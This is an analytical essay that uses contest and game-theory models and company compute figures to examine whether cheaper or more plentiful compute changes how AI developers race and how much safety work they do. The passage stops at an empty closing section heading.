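# Whether abundant compute reduces competitive racing among AI developers

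## Racing, compute and the competing claims

A few companies train the most capable AI systems, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The highest capability that any of these developers has reached at a given date is called the frontier. Each developer tries to match or surpass the others. This competition worries people who study AI risk, because a developer that fears losing has a reason to skip tests it would otherwise run.

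The main thing AI developers buy is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train, study and run AI models. People disagree about whether developers would race less if compute became much cheaper or more plentiful. Some expect abundant compute to reduce racing, others expect it to increase racing, and a third group thinks compute has little to do with whether developers race at all. Part of this disagreement is real, and part of it arises because people use the words "racing" and "abundant" loosely.

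### The three uses of compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms. Unlike the other two, compute is a physical good, so two developers can run the same published algorithm at the same time but can't both have the same chip for the same hour. People measure compute in arithmetic operations, chip-hours or dollars, depending on what they want to compare.

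A developer can use its chips for inference, capability research or safety research. Inference means running a finished model for customers, for example to answer questions or write code. Capability research covers both training stronger models and trying out better methods. Safety research aims to make models less likely to cause harm. All three use the same chips, so in the economic model in Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an extra chip-hour for safety has to come from inference or capability research. The model starts with 50 percent of compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for inference. These shares are assumptions, and real developers publish much less detail about how they divide their compute.

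The best recent figures come from Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). At most 27 percent of that went to serving paying customers, and at least 66 percent went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. The breakdown does not list safety research separately. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so the chips can move from one use to another.

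OpenAI's spending was split similarly two years earlier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and about $2 billion on compute for inference. The estimate is based on documents that investors saw in September 2024, and it probably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI also found that the final training runs for released models take only a small share of research and development spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. At frontier developers, much of the rest pays for experiments to find out which ideas work.

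It is harder to say how much compute safety work could use, because some kinds compete hard for chips while others need very few. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had then secured, over four years, to research on controlling superhuman systems. Gan cites this pledge alongside newer proposals for minimum safety shares. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog essay, gives a rough guess of $25 million for running a set of dangerous-capability tests on a finished model, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more needed to train it. People at AI companies told the blogger that most of the burden came from other things, such as complexity and personnel.

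### Three senses of racing

Racing means developing faster, or with less safety work, than a developer would choose if its rivals' progress did not matter to it. A developer with no rivals might still hurry because customers pay for better models, but that would not be racing. Racing is hard to measure because nobody can directly observe what a developer would do without rivals.

People who say that developers are racing may have any of three things in mind.

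Racing can make the frontier advance sooner than it otherwise would. Epoch AI gives a small example in its account of GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained on less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. More training would have taken more time, and OpenAI likely chose a smaller final training run because of market pressure to release sooner.

Developers also race on spending. They bid for chips, sign long contracts and build data centres because their rivals do. Spending and the speed of development often rise together, but not always. If every developer doubles its budget in a year when chip prices also double, they all spend more without developing AI any faster.

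The most important sense of racing for safety is doing less safety work per step of capability. If a developer cuts its testing of each new model from six months to three because a competitor is about to release, it is racing in this sense even if its budget hasn't changed. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe how such cuts spread. A company that reduces its safety work to gain speed improves its own expected position and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to do the same. Writers call this a race to the bottom. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), which deals with states, uses the same phrase for the rush to deploy a risky technology before a competitor gets the benefits of being first.

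### Four senses of abundance

"Abundant compute" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that a dollar buys more chip-hours, that there are more chips worldwide or among the leading developers, that compute is spread more evenly between large and small developers, or that a developer willing to pay the going price can get the chips it wants without waiting.

The total supply of compute can grow while unmet demand for it also grows, as some evidence from 2026 suggests. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has bought compute on a vast scale and still tells investors that customer demand exceeds what it can supply. When it runs short, it buys compute on short contracts, which typically cost more per unit. In a May 2026 estimate that appears in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Emberson and Sevilla found that demand for model output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

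An invented example also shows how far the senses of racing can diverge. Two developers each spend $10 billion a year on compute at $2 per chip-hour, which buys each of them 5 billion chip-hours. Ignoring compute used to serve customers, each puts 90% into capability research and 10% into safety. One step of capability takes 4.5 billion chip-hours, so each developer takes one step a year. If the price then halves, factories can meet the extra demand, and both developers keep the same budgets and shares, each takes two steps a year.

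The two developers spend the same as before but move twice as fast. Each step still gets half a billion chip-hours of safety compute. But if much of the safety work depends on people, and each developer keeps the same safety staff, those staff have half as many months to work on each step. Whether the extra speed counts as racing depends on what the two developers would have done without each other.

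The example also assumes that doubling compute doubles research speed, which is generous. In the main scenario, Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so doubling compute speeds up research by about 41 percent.

### The competing claims

People who expect abundant compute to reduce racing argue that it would remove one reason to move early. Askell and colleagues count early access to scarce hardware among the advantages of going first, but if anyone could buy chips at any time, developers would not need to fight over them. Safety teams might also get more compute, since a developer with some to spare can share it with them without turning customers away. Finally, a leading developer with far more compute than anyone else may be able to slow down deliberately for safety's sake, which is known as pacing, and still keep its lead. This last argument applies only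 if the leader gets most of the extra compute, not if chips are spread evenly.

Cheap compute could increase the pressure to race by making speed cheaper, since people generally buy more of something when its price falls. A developer that could not afford to match a rival's push now can, and the rival knows this. The value of extra speed depends on how much it improves a developer's chance of winning, which economists model with a contest success function. Cheap compute may also bring in new competitors. Sastry and colleagues point out that developers cannot build and serve large models without large amounts of compute. A lower price therefore makes it easier to enter the field. With more competitors using similar equipment, the first developer has a smaller lead over the next. Askell and colleagues argue that cooperation on safety is harder when the front-runners are close, because each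 has more to gain by abandoning it.

A third view, at odds with both camps, is that developers race because of the prize, meaning whatever a developer gains by being ahead beyond what it would earn at equal standing, such as customers who never switch or control over a technology that outruns everyone else's. On this view, developers will race for a large prize whether chips are scarce or plentiful, with compute affecting only how fast the race goes, and they won't race for a small one. Askell and colleagues allow that the prize may be small, since companies that enter a market late can copy the pioneer's research and often do better. Where being first brings little, they argue, companies have less reason to cut safety for speed. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing as describing a large prize. On that reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose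 to its rivals unless it gets AI systems to improve their successors, and that it will not slow down unless the whole industry does. A bigger supply of chips would not obviously change either position.

These views can both be true. A fall in the price of compute could ease competitive pressure by ending the queue for chips, and add to it by bringing in several new competitors in the same year. It is hard to work out which effect is bigger for each kind of racing.

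### The prisoner's dilemma, and why some writers reject it

Much of the argument about AI racing uses the prisoner's dilemma, an example from game theory. Suppose two developers, A and B, can each be careful or hurry. The numbers show how well each does, with A's first.

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A hurries** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 2 by being careful and 3 by hurrying. If B hurries, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by hurrying. So A does better by hurrying whatever B does, and B can reason the same way. Both hurry and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by being careful.

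Both developers hurrying is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. Both taking care is not an equilibrium, because either developer could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by hurrying.

Many researchers treat the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as one. But a race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the developers' payoffs have a particular structure, and they might not.

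A race is not a prisoner's dilemma if both developers would rather hurry together than be careful together. Game theorists call that game Deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a race game with this structure in each round. A player earns 2 points when both play unsafe and 1 when both play safe. The dilemma appears only when the risk of losing everything builds up over the whole race. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Once the chance of disaster passes about 13 percent, both would have been better off playing safe, even though the unsafe move stays tempting in every round.

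Other writers think the prisoner's dilemma is wrong in the opposite direction, and that developers have better reasons to hold back than the table shows. Suppose winning the race is worth *W*, losing it is worth −*W*, and a disaster is worth −*D* to both sides. Whichever system wins causes a disaster with probability *d*. If nobody builds, both get 0. If only A builds, A can expect (1 − *d*)*W* − *dD*. If both build with even chances of winning, the possible win and loss cancel, and each can expect −*dD*.

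If B builds, A does better by building too, because A faces the same danger either way and building gives it a chance to win. If B holds back, A gains by building only when (1 − *d*)*W* is greater than *dD*, which means *d* must be below *W*/(*W* + *D*). If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a Stag Hunt above it. The Stag Hunt has two equilibria, one where both build and one where both hold back, and both players prefer the second.

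In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back is worthless without enforcement, because each side would break it even if it were sure the other would keep it. In a Stag Hunt, each side wants to keep the promise as long as it trusts the other enough. To determine how much trust is enough, Askell and colleagues compare the expected values of cooperating and defecting, given the probability that the other side cooperates. With *d* at 20 percent in the example above, A should hold back if it thinks B is at least about 44 percent likely to do so.

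None of this proves that the real race is a Stag Hunt, because the argument assumes that both developers assign the same value to *d*, and they may not. A developer that trusts its own methods may think a disaster is unlikely if it wins, and so be tempted to build regardless of what its rival does. A more cautious rival that knows this has less reason to wait.

These payoffs don't include the price of compute, but it could still matter by changing the cost of building, the size of the prize or the chance of a disaster. It could also change how many chances developers get to respond to each other. Cooperation is usually easier when the same players meet repeatedly, because each can punish the other for earlier cheating. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single meeting, leaving little time to punish cheating.

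## What cheaper compute does in a simple contest

In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer can only be careful or hurry, and neither choice has a price. Working out what cheaper compute does requires a model in which developers decide how much compute to buy. The simplest such model is the Tullock contest. The economist Gordon Tullock developed it to study rent-seeking, in which companies spend money competing for a favour that only one of them can get, such as a monopoly licence.

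In *The theory of contests*, Corchón describes a contest by its competitors, the effort each can make, the cost of that effort, the prize, and the contest success function, which turns efforts into chances of winning. For AI developers, the effort is compute. In the basic version, abundant compute means a lower cost per chip-hour.

### Why the price cancels out

Suppose *n* identical developers compete for a prize worth *V*, and compute costs *c* per chip-hour. Each developer's chance of winning equals its share of all the compute they buy, so a developer with 10 billion of 40 billion chip-hours wins with a probability of 25 percent. If a developer buys *x* chip-hours and its rivals buy *R* between them, its expected profit is

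*Vx*/(*x* + *R*) − *cx*

The first term is the prize times the chance of winning it, and the second is the cost of compute. One more chip-hour raises the first term by *VR*/(*x* + *R*)². This gain shrinks as *x* grows, so the developer buys compute until the gain from one more chip-hour falls to its price, *c*.

Because the developers are identical, they all buy the same amount. The rivals together buy (*n* − 1)*x*, and everyone together buys *nx*. Putting these into the condition gives *V*(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*x*) = *c*, so each developer buys

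*x* = (*n* − 1)*V*/(*n*²*c*)

Each developer's spending is the amount of compute it buys times the price, which comes to (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*². Together, the developers spend (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*. Neither amount depends on the price. Corchón proves that the contest has no other Nash equilibrium.

If four developers compete for a $100 billion prize, they spend $75 billion in total, or $18.75 billion each, whatever the price of compute. Halving that price from $2 to $1 per chip-hour raises each developer's compute from about 9.4 billion chip-hours to 18.75 billion.

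Developers don't keep the savings because each can improve its chance of winning by buying more compute. Suppose the price has just fallen to $1 and a developer's three rivals haven't reacted yet. If the developer buys about 24.9 billion chip-hours, its chance of winning rises from 25 to 47 percent. The other three have the same opportunity. Once all four have adjusted, each is back to a 25 percent chance and an expected profit of $6.25 billion, the same as before the price fell.

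A developer that accounts for a quarter of all spending on compute gets a quarter of the compute, whatever a chip-hour costs. The price therefore doesn't affect how a developer's spending changes its chance of winning, so each developer faces the same decision about how much to spend as before. This holds for any contest success function in which doubling everyone's effort doesn't change the odds, as long as every unit of compute costs the same.

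In this model, all spending on compute is racing, because a developer without rivals would need only a single chip-hour to win the prize. Halving the price of compute doesn't change how much developers spend, but it doubles the compute they buy. Racing therefore stays the same when measured by spending and increases when measured by speed. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, developers move about 41 percent faster.

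### Diminishing returns and luck

Extra compute may do less and less for a developer's chances. Modelers usually represent this by raising each developer's compute to a power, ε, before working out the shares. With ε at one half, a developer needs four times a rival's compute to be twice as likely to win.

Corchón's formula for total spending then becomes ε(*n* − 1)*V*/*n*, which still doesn't include the price of compute. In the example, total spending falls from $75 billion to $37.5 billion because there is less to gain from outbidding a rival. Halving the price from $2 to $1 per chip-hour again doubles the compute each developer buys, from about 4.7 billion chip-hours to 9.4 billion. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) points out that a contest with steeply rising costs is equivalent to this one. If the cost of effort rises with its square, competitors spend half as much of the prize as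 they would if cost rose in proportion to effort.

Returns can also be increasing, so that a small advantage in compute brings a large advantage in the odds. Tullock noticed that when ε is above *n*/(*n* − 1), or 1.33 for four developers, the formula implies that together they spend more than the prize is worth. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* contrasts this with Richard Posner's 1975 argument that free entry would make spending equal the prize. Tullock's result can't be an equilibrium, since a developer that expects a loss would do better to stay out. According to *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), expected profits instead fall to zero, so on average the competitors together spend as much as the prize is worth.

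With returns that steep, competitors may have no stable plan and have to randomise how much they spend. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026), which models developers competing for rank on public tests, similarly finds that developers settle on steady investments if diminishing returns are strong enough, but may not otherwise. The price still cancels out in the Tullock version, because the argument about dollars works for any ε.

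The result is the same in a different kind of contest. In *Search Contests* (2026), competitors pay for random draws until they find a result they are willing to enter, much as a developer runs experiments to find a better training method. Total spending always equals the prize. With four competitors, a prize of $100 billion and draws at $1 billion each, a competitor accepts 4 percent of its draws and makes 25 of them on average. If the cost of a draw halves, it accepts only 2 percent and makes 50 on average, so it still spends an average of $25 billion.

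The result fails in some contests. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) covers a case where each competitor's performance depends on luck as well as effort, and the cost of effort is a constant times its square. Its formula implies that halving that constant doubles both effort and spending. In a contest like this, abundant compute would increase racing on spending as well as on speed.

Which version fits AI better depends on what decides the winner. In a Tullock contest, 20 billion chip-hours against 10 billion gives the same odds as 2 billion against 1 billion. If a developer wins by getting a big enough lead in capability, the ratio of compute may not decide who wins. But if every doubling of compute adds the same amount of capability, a given lead always requires the same ratio of compute, and the price of compute cancels out again.

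### A fixed supply of chips and a growing prize

So far we have assumed that developers can buy as many chips as they like at the going price. In the short run, though, factories can make only a limited number. Suppose they can supply 37.5 billion chip-hours in total. The four developers still want to spend a total of $75 billion, so the price settles at $2 per chip-hour. If factories double their output, the price falls to $1, total spending stays at $75 billion, and every developer gets twice as much compute.

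This holds even if the developers are big enough to move the price. If each commits a budget and the market divides the chips in proportion to the budgets, each developer's share of the chips equals its share of total spending, as in the original contest. In this model, a larger total supply increases the pace just as a lower price does.

By contrast, a larger prize raises spending but not the amount of compute used when supply is fixed. If *V* doubles to $200 billion, total spending doubles to $150 billion and the price of compute doubles to $4. Each developer has the same number of chips as before, so all the extra money goes to the companies that sell compute.

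*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that installed compute doubles every six months whatever developers do. Developers choose only what share of it to put into capability research.

The assumption that *V* is fixed is harder to defend. Better models can do more kinds of work, so research may enlarge the market that developers compete for. Corchón allows for this by adding to the prize an amount that grows with everyone's effort. Suppose the prize starts at $100 billion and each chip-hour a developer buys adds 50 cents to it. At $2 per chip-hour, the four developers buy 12.5 billion chip-hours each and spend $100 billion in total. At $1, they buy 37.5 billion each and spend $150 billion in total.

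In this version of the model, a cheaper chip increases both kinds of racing, and compute triples, rather than doubling as it did in the basic model. The effect of cheaper chips therefore depends a good deal on whether compute enlarges the market or only determines who gets it. The prize grows from $125 billion to $175 billion, but each developer still expects a profit of $6.25 billion.

### Unequal prices

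Some developers pay less for compute because they design their own chips or partner with a cloud company, while export controls raise the cost for others. In Corchón's formula for two developers, the first buys *Vc*₂/(*c*₁ + *c*₂)² chip-hours, where *V* is the prize, *c*₁ is the price it pays per chip-hour and *c*₂ is the price its rival pays. The table shows three cases with a prize of $100 billion.

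| Prices paid by A and B | A's compute (billion chip-hours) | B's compute (billion chip-hours) | Total spending | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 and $4 | 6.25 | 6.25 | $50 billion | 50% |
| $1 and $4 | 16 | 4 | $32 billion | 80% |
| $1 and $1 | 25 | 25 | $50 billion | 50% |

When only A's price falls from $4 to $1, total spending drops from 0.50*V* to 0.32*V*. B is less likely to win, so it buys less, and A doesn't need to spend as much to stay ahead. But A's compute rises from 0.0625*V* to 0.16*V*, so the developer at the frontier moves faster than before, even though racing would appear to have eased if measured by budgets.

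If B then gets the lower price too, the contest is close again, so A raises its purchases from 16 billion to 25 billion chip-hours and total spending returns to $50 billion. Giving both developers cheap compute therefore produces more racing, in both speed and spending, than giving it to only one. This supports part of the argument that a leader with far more compute than its rivals has less to fear, though A in this model uses its advantage to win and never slows down.

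A developer drops out of the contest if its price for compute is too high. If two developers pay $1 per unit of compute, a third buys compute only if its price is below $2. An export control that raises a company's price above such a threshold removes a competitor, and lowering the price below it again brings the company back. When three developers all pay $1, total spending is about $67 billion, up from $50 billion with two.

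By contrast, cutting the price of compute by the same proportion for everyone attracts no new competitors. Expected profit in the basic contest is *V*/*n*², where *V* is the prize and *n* is the number of developers, so it doesn't depend on the price. Cheaper compute brings in competitors only if it lowers a cost they have to pay before they can compete. Suppose a newcomer first needs 2.5 billion chip-hours to build a basic model. At $2 per chip-hour, this costs $5 billion and there is room for four developers, since a fifth would cut each one's expected profit from the contest to $4 billion, less than the cost of entry. At $1, entry costs $2.5 billion and there is room for six. The six together spend $83 billion on the contest itself, compared with $75 billion for the four.

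### What patent races add

In the Tullock contest, developers buy compute once and one of them wins. The model leaves out time, even though a race depends on who finishes first. Economists included time in their models of patent races, where the first company to make a discovery gets the exclusive right to it. Askell and colleagues suggested that competition between AI companies might resemble a patent race, though they acknowledged that a company could choose to stay close behind the leader.

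In Loury's model (*Market Structure And Innovation*, 1979), each company invests once at the start. The investment determines its rate of success, which is its chance per unit of time of making the discovery. The date of the discovery is random, but a company with twice its rival's rate is twice as likely to finish first. The chance of winning such a race takes the Tullock form, as *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) notes, so there is a reason to use that formula beyond convenience.

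In Loury's model, adding rivals makes each company invest less, because each has a smaller chance of winning. The discovery still comes earlier, since more companies are looking for it. Loury also finds that companies invest more than would be best for all of them together. *Distributional Competition* (2026) generalizes this conclusion, showing that competing companies are at least as likely to have made the discovery by any given date as they would be if a planner chose for all of them.

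Companies in Loury's model value a prize more if it comes sooner, so the price of compute no longer cancels out exactly. If a company's rate of success is proportional to its compute, cheaper compute makes the prize arrive sooner. The prize is then worth slightly more today, so companies spend a little more. The effect disappears for very patient companies.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed one assumption so that companies pay for research continuously until one of them wins. This reversed one of the main results, and more rivals now make each company invest more. A company pays for extra speed only until the race ends, which happens sooner with more rivals.

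AI developers commit to some compute costs in advance, such as data centres and long contracts, but they can stop paying for chips rented by the month when the race ends. It is therefore unclear whether a new competitor makes each existing developer buy more compute or less. In Gan's model, adding developers gives each one more reason to speed up if the total danger doesn't depend on how many there are. If every additional developer brings its own danger, each may put a smaller share of its compute into research.

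Continuing costs also mean that cheaper compute can raise developers' annual budgets even if the prize hasn't changed. Suppose that a developer's rate of success rises with the square root of the compute it uses, and ignore discounting. If we add a price for compute to Lee and Wilde's formula, halving that price makes each developer use four times as much compute per month. Monthly spending doubles, the race takes half as long on average, and total spending over the race stays the same.

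In both of these models, companies choose their effort once, while later models let them watch each other and respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) credits a 1983 paper by Fudenberg and colleagues with introducing patent races with several stages. It groups that paper with work by Harris and Vickers on how companies preempt and overtake each other, and give up when they fall behind.

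Harris and Vickers' 1987 model is a tug-of-war. *On the Trail of Lost Pennies* (2022) describes it as a series of Lee and Wilde's races, in which each win moves a marker one step towards the winner's end of a line. A company gets the patent when the marker reaches its end. A company that is far behind has to win many rounds to get there, so it has little reason to pay for the next one. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) summarises this work as finding that companies are most willing to increase their research when they are close together in the race.

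Discouragement also limits how much of the prize's value competitors can spend trying to win it. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that expected spending in such contests stays below the value of the prize. The limit rises towards the full value as the minimum number of rounds needed to win increases. But more discouragement does not always mean less effort. In *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026), total effort rises when competitors suppress each other moderately, and falls only once suppression is so strong that they begin to randomise.

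If each round is a Tullock contest and every developer pays the same price for compute, cheaper chips don't directly change spending in any round. They change it by affecting the size of the lead, when they help a laggard catch up or put the leader too far ahead to catch.

How much a lead is worth depends on whether rivals can copy it. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, surveys the theory and finds that no prediction about competition and innovation holds under all conditions. Competition generally strengthens the incentive to innovate when an inventor can keep exclusive rights and weakens it when others can use the same invention, though there are exceptions in both cases. A company that already earns a large profit from its old product also gains less by replacing it. Two developers that pay the same for compute may therefore gain very different amounts from taking the lead.

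### Safety and shared danger

A developer in the simple contest decides only how much compute to buy. It can't skip tests to save time or use spare chips for safety research, so the model doesn't cover racing in the sense that matters most for safety.

The other large omission is the risk of disaster. In a Tullock contest, somebody always wins and the losers lose only what they spent, so the extra speed looks harmless. The four developers in the earlier example each expect a profit of $6.25 billion at either price. Suppose that moving faster at the lower price raises the chance of a disaster by 5 percentage points, and that a disaster would cost each of them $100 billion. If they buy as much compute at each price as they did in that example, cheaper chips lower each developer's expected profit by $5 billion without improving its chance of winning.

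A developer that knew this would buy somewhat less. But it would count only the harm to itself, while the other three developers would bear most of the danger its speed adds. Gan calls this the hazard externality. It gives developers a reason to move too fast even when there is no prize for coming first, and the simple contest leaves it out.

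## Models in which compute is split between capability and safety

In other models, developers also choose how much effort to put into safety, knowing that a safer system will come later or perform worse. Cheaper compute can then help a developer protect everyone or beat its rivals, and which effect is larger depends on the model.

### Safety as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work starts from. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

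A team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.5 scores 0.3 and loses to a team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.4. The less capable team wins because it took more risk, and it has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. Teams with an enmity of 0 don't mind who wins, while those with an enmity of 1 consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity serves as the prize in this model, since it is how much more a team gets when it wins than when a rival does.

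Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team can win only if its safety is lower than the leader's by more than Δ. If the leader's safety is *s*, the second team could win with a safety level just under *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff would equal that safety level. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The leader is secure only if the second team prefers to lose, which requires *s* to be at most Δ/*e*.

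With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of a disaster is 70 percent. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance rises to 90 percent. The leader wins in both cases, but must give up more safety to stay ahead of a close rival. If enmity falls to 0.5, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.6.

Teams choose more safety when they know less about capabilities. Suppose that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum, μ, and that no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But the team had a 1 in *n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only adds danger. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*). With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams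 choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of a disaster is 50 percent. When they know each other's capabilities, it is 67 percent on average. Developers that can count each other's chips have a fair idea of their relative capabilities, which in this model raises the risk of disaster.

### If equal access to compute narrows the gaps

Armstrong and colleagues don't include compute in their model, and each team starts with a given level of capability. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends the model, defines capability as how quickly a company could develop transformative AI without safety precautions, given its talent, money and other resources. Compute is one of those resources, so spreading it more evenly should bring companies' capabilities closer together.

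The table applies the formula for known capabilities to three teams with an enmity of 1.

| What extra compute does | Range of capabilities | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 to 1 | 75% |
| Helps the weaker teams catch up, halving every gap | 0.5 to 1 | 88% |
| Adds the same amount to every team's capability | 1 to 2 | 75% |
| Doubles every team's capability | 0 to 2 | 53% |

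Equal access to compute makes a disaster more likely in this model because the average lead is half as long. Adding the same amount to everyone's capability changes nothing. Doubling everyone's capability makes the race safer, since leads get longer while the most a team can gain by skipping all its safety work is still 1.

A general fall in the price of compute probably looks most like the third row. If every doubling of compute adds the same amount of capability, all three teams gain equally when each buys twice as much. The fourth row applies only if capability grows in proportion to compute while the benefit of skipping safety stays fixed. That assumption is hard to defend, because a developer with more chips can also get more done in the months it saves by not testing. So in this model, the distribution of compute among teams matters much more than the total amount.

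Cheaper compute could also bring in more teams. If teams know one another's capabilities, which range from 0 to 1, and enmity is 1, going from three teams to six raises the chance of a disaster from 75 to 86 percent, because the top two are usually closer in capability. Armstrong and colleagues find that more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. This happens only when capability matters much more than risk-taking. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities of up to 4, for example, the chance of disaster is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five.

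### Adding the price of compute

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy compute at a price *r* and divide it between performance and safety. Developers buy much of their capability, so a model that fixes capability at the start can't show how developers respond to prices. The paper focuses on compute partly because developers can adjust their hardware to a change in price more easily than they can adjust their research staff.

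If a developer uses *X*ₚ units of compute for performance and *X*ₛ units for safety, it gets

*p* = *BX*ₚᵝ

*s* = *AX*ₛᵅ/*p*ᶿ

Here *p* is performance and *s* is safety. The constants *B* and *A* measure how productive performance work and safety work are, respectively. The exponents β and α measure how strongly performance and safety respond to compute. For example, if β is 0.5, quadrupling compute doubles performance.

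The exponent θ, the safety-performance tradeoff, measures how much harder a given level of safety is to reach as capability increases. When θ is 0, a more capable system is no harder to make safe. When it is 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the developer does more safety work. θ can also be negative, if better systems are easier to make safe or if only safe ones perform well in the market. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both safe and capable.

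In this model, a developer's safety is its odds of avoiding a disaster. Odds of 4 mean four chances of avoiding a disaster for every chance of causing one, or an 80 percent probability of avoiding it. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster, whether it wins or loses the race, and the probability that none of them does, σ, is the product of their separate probabilities of avoiding one.

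Developers win in proportion to their performance, as in the Tullock contest. If the prize is worth 1, a disaster costs each developer *d*, and a developer's chance of winning is *q*, then its expected payoff is

σ*q* − (1 − σ)*d* − *r*(*X*ₛ + *X*ₚ)

The first term is the prize, which the winner collects only if there is no disaster. The second is the expected loss from a disaster, and the third is the cost of compute. A developer gains from its own safety work because a disaster would destroy the prize. But it alone pays for that work, while all the other developers also benefit.

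### When expensive compute is safer

For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price of compute makes everyone safer if and only if θ > α/β. Below that threshold, a lower price is safer. (One sentence in the paper's introduction states the condition the wrong way round, but the formal claim and the algebra behind it agree on this version.)

The condition follows from what happens when a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by *c*. The extra safety work multiplies its safety odds by *c* to the power α, and the extra performance divides them by *c* to the power θβ, so the odds improve only if α is greater than θβ. More loosely, extra compute is safe when safety work can keep up with the problems that extra performance creates.

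Suppose two developers each have safety odds of 4, and α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold for θ is 1. Each developer has an 80 percent chance of avoiding a disaster, and the chance that both avoid one is 64 percent. The price of compute then falls to a quarter of its previous level, and each developer buys four times as much and splits it in the same proportions as before. Performance doubles, and the extra safety work alone would double the safety odds.

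If θ is 0.5, doubling performance divides the odds by 1.41. The fall in price then leaves the odds at 5.7 instead of 4 and raises the joint chance of no disaster from 64 to 72 percent. If θ is 2, doubling performance divides the odds by 4, so the same fall in price lowers the odds to 2 and the joint chance to 44 percent.

### Developers change the split

Developers wouldn't keep the same split, though, and this makes a big difference to the second case. Each buys compute for safety, and compute for performance, until one more unit of either is worth only what it costs. For two identical developers, the payoff above then gives these amounts of spending:

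*rX*ₛ = ασ(½ + *d*)/(1 + *s*)

*rX*ₚ = βσ[¼ − θ(½ + *d*)/(1 + *s*)]

The first line means that developers put less into safety as their odds improve, because there is less danger left to remove. The second means that they hold back on performance when their odds are poor, because pushing further would endanger the prize.

The table shows the solutions to these conditions for the same fall in price, assuming that a developer loses only the prize in a disaster (*d* = 0). The joint chance of no disaster starts at 64 percent in every row.

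| θ | Chance of no disaster, old split | Chance of no disaster, new split | Share of compute for safety | Growth in performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72% | 70% | falls from 33% to 28% | 114% |
| 1 | 64% | 64% | stays at 40% | 100% |
| 2 | 44% | 61% | rises from 67% to 78% | 52% |

The direction is the same as before, but the damage at θ = 2 is much smaller, and it has a limit. If the safety odds fell to 3, the bracket in the second line would be zero and developers would stop paying for performance. The joint chance of no disaster in this example therefore stays above 56 percent, however cheap compute becomes. This limit depends on developers knowing how dangerous their systems are, because a developer that wrongly thinks its odds are 10 has no reason to limit its spending on performance.

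Performance grows in all three rows, so cheaper compute speeds up development whatever the tradeoff. At θ = 2, developers put a larger share of their compute into safety than before but are more likely to cause a disaster, while at θ = 0.5 they put in a smaller share and are less likely to cause one. Judging racing by the share of compute that goes to safety would therefore give the wrong direction of change in both cases.

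### Cheap compute for one developer

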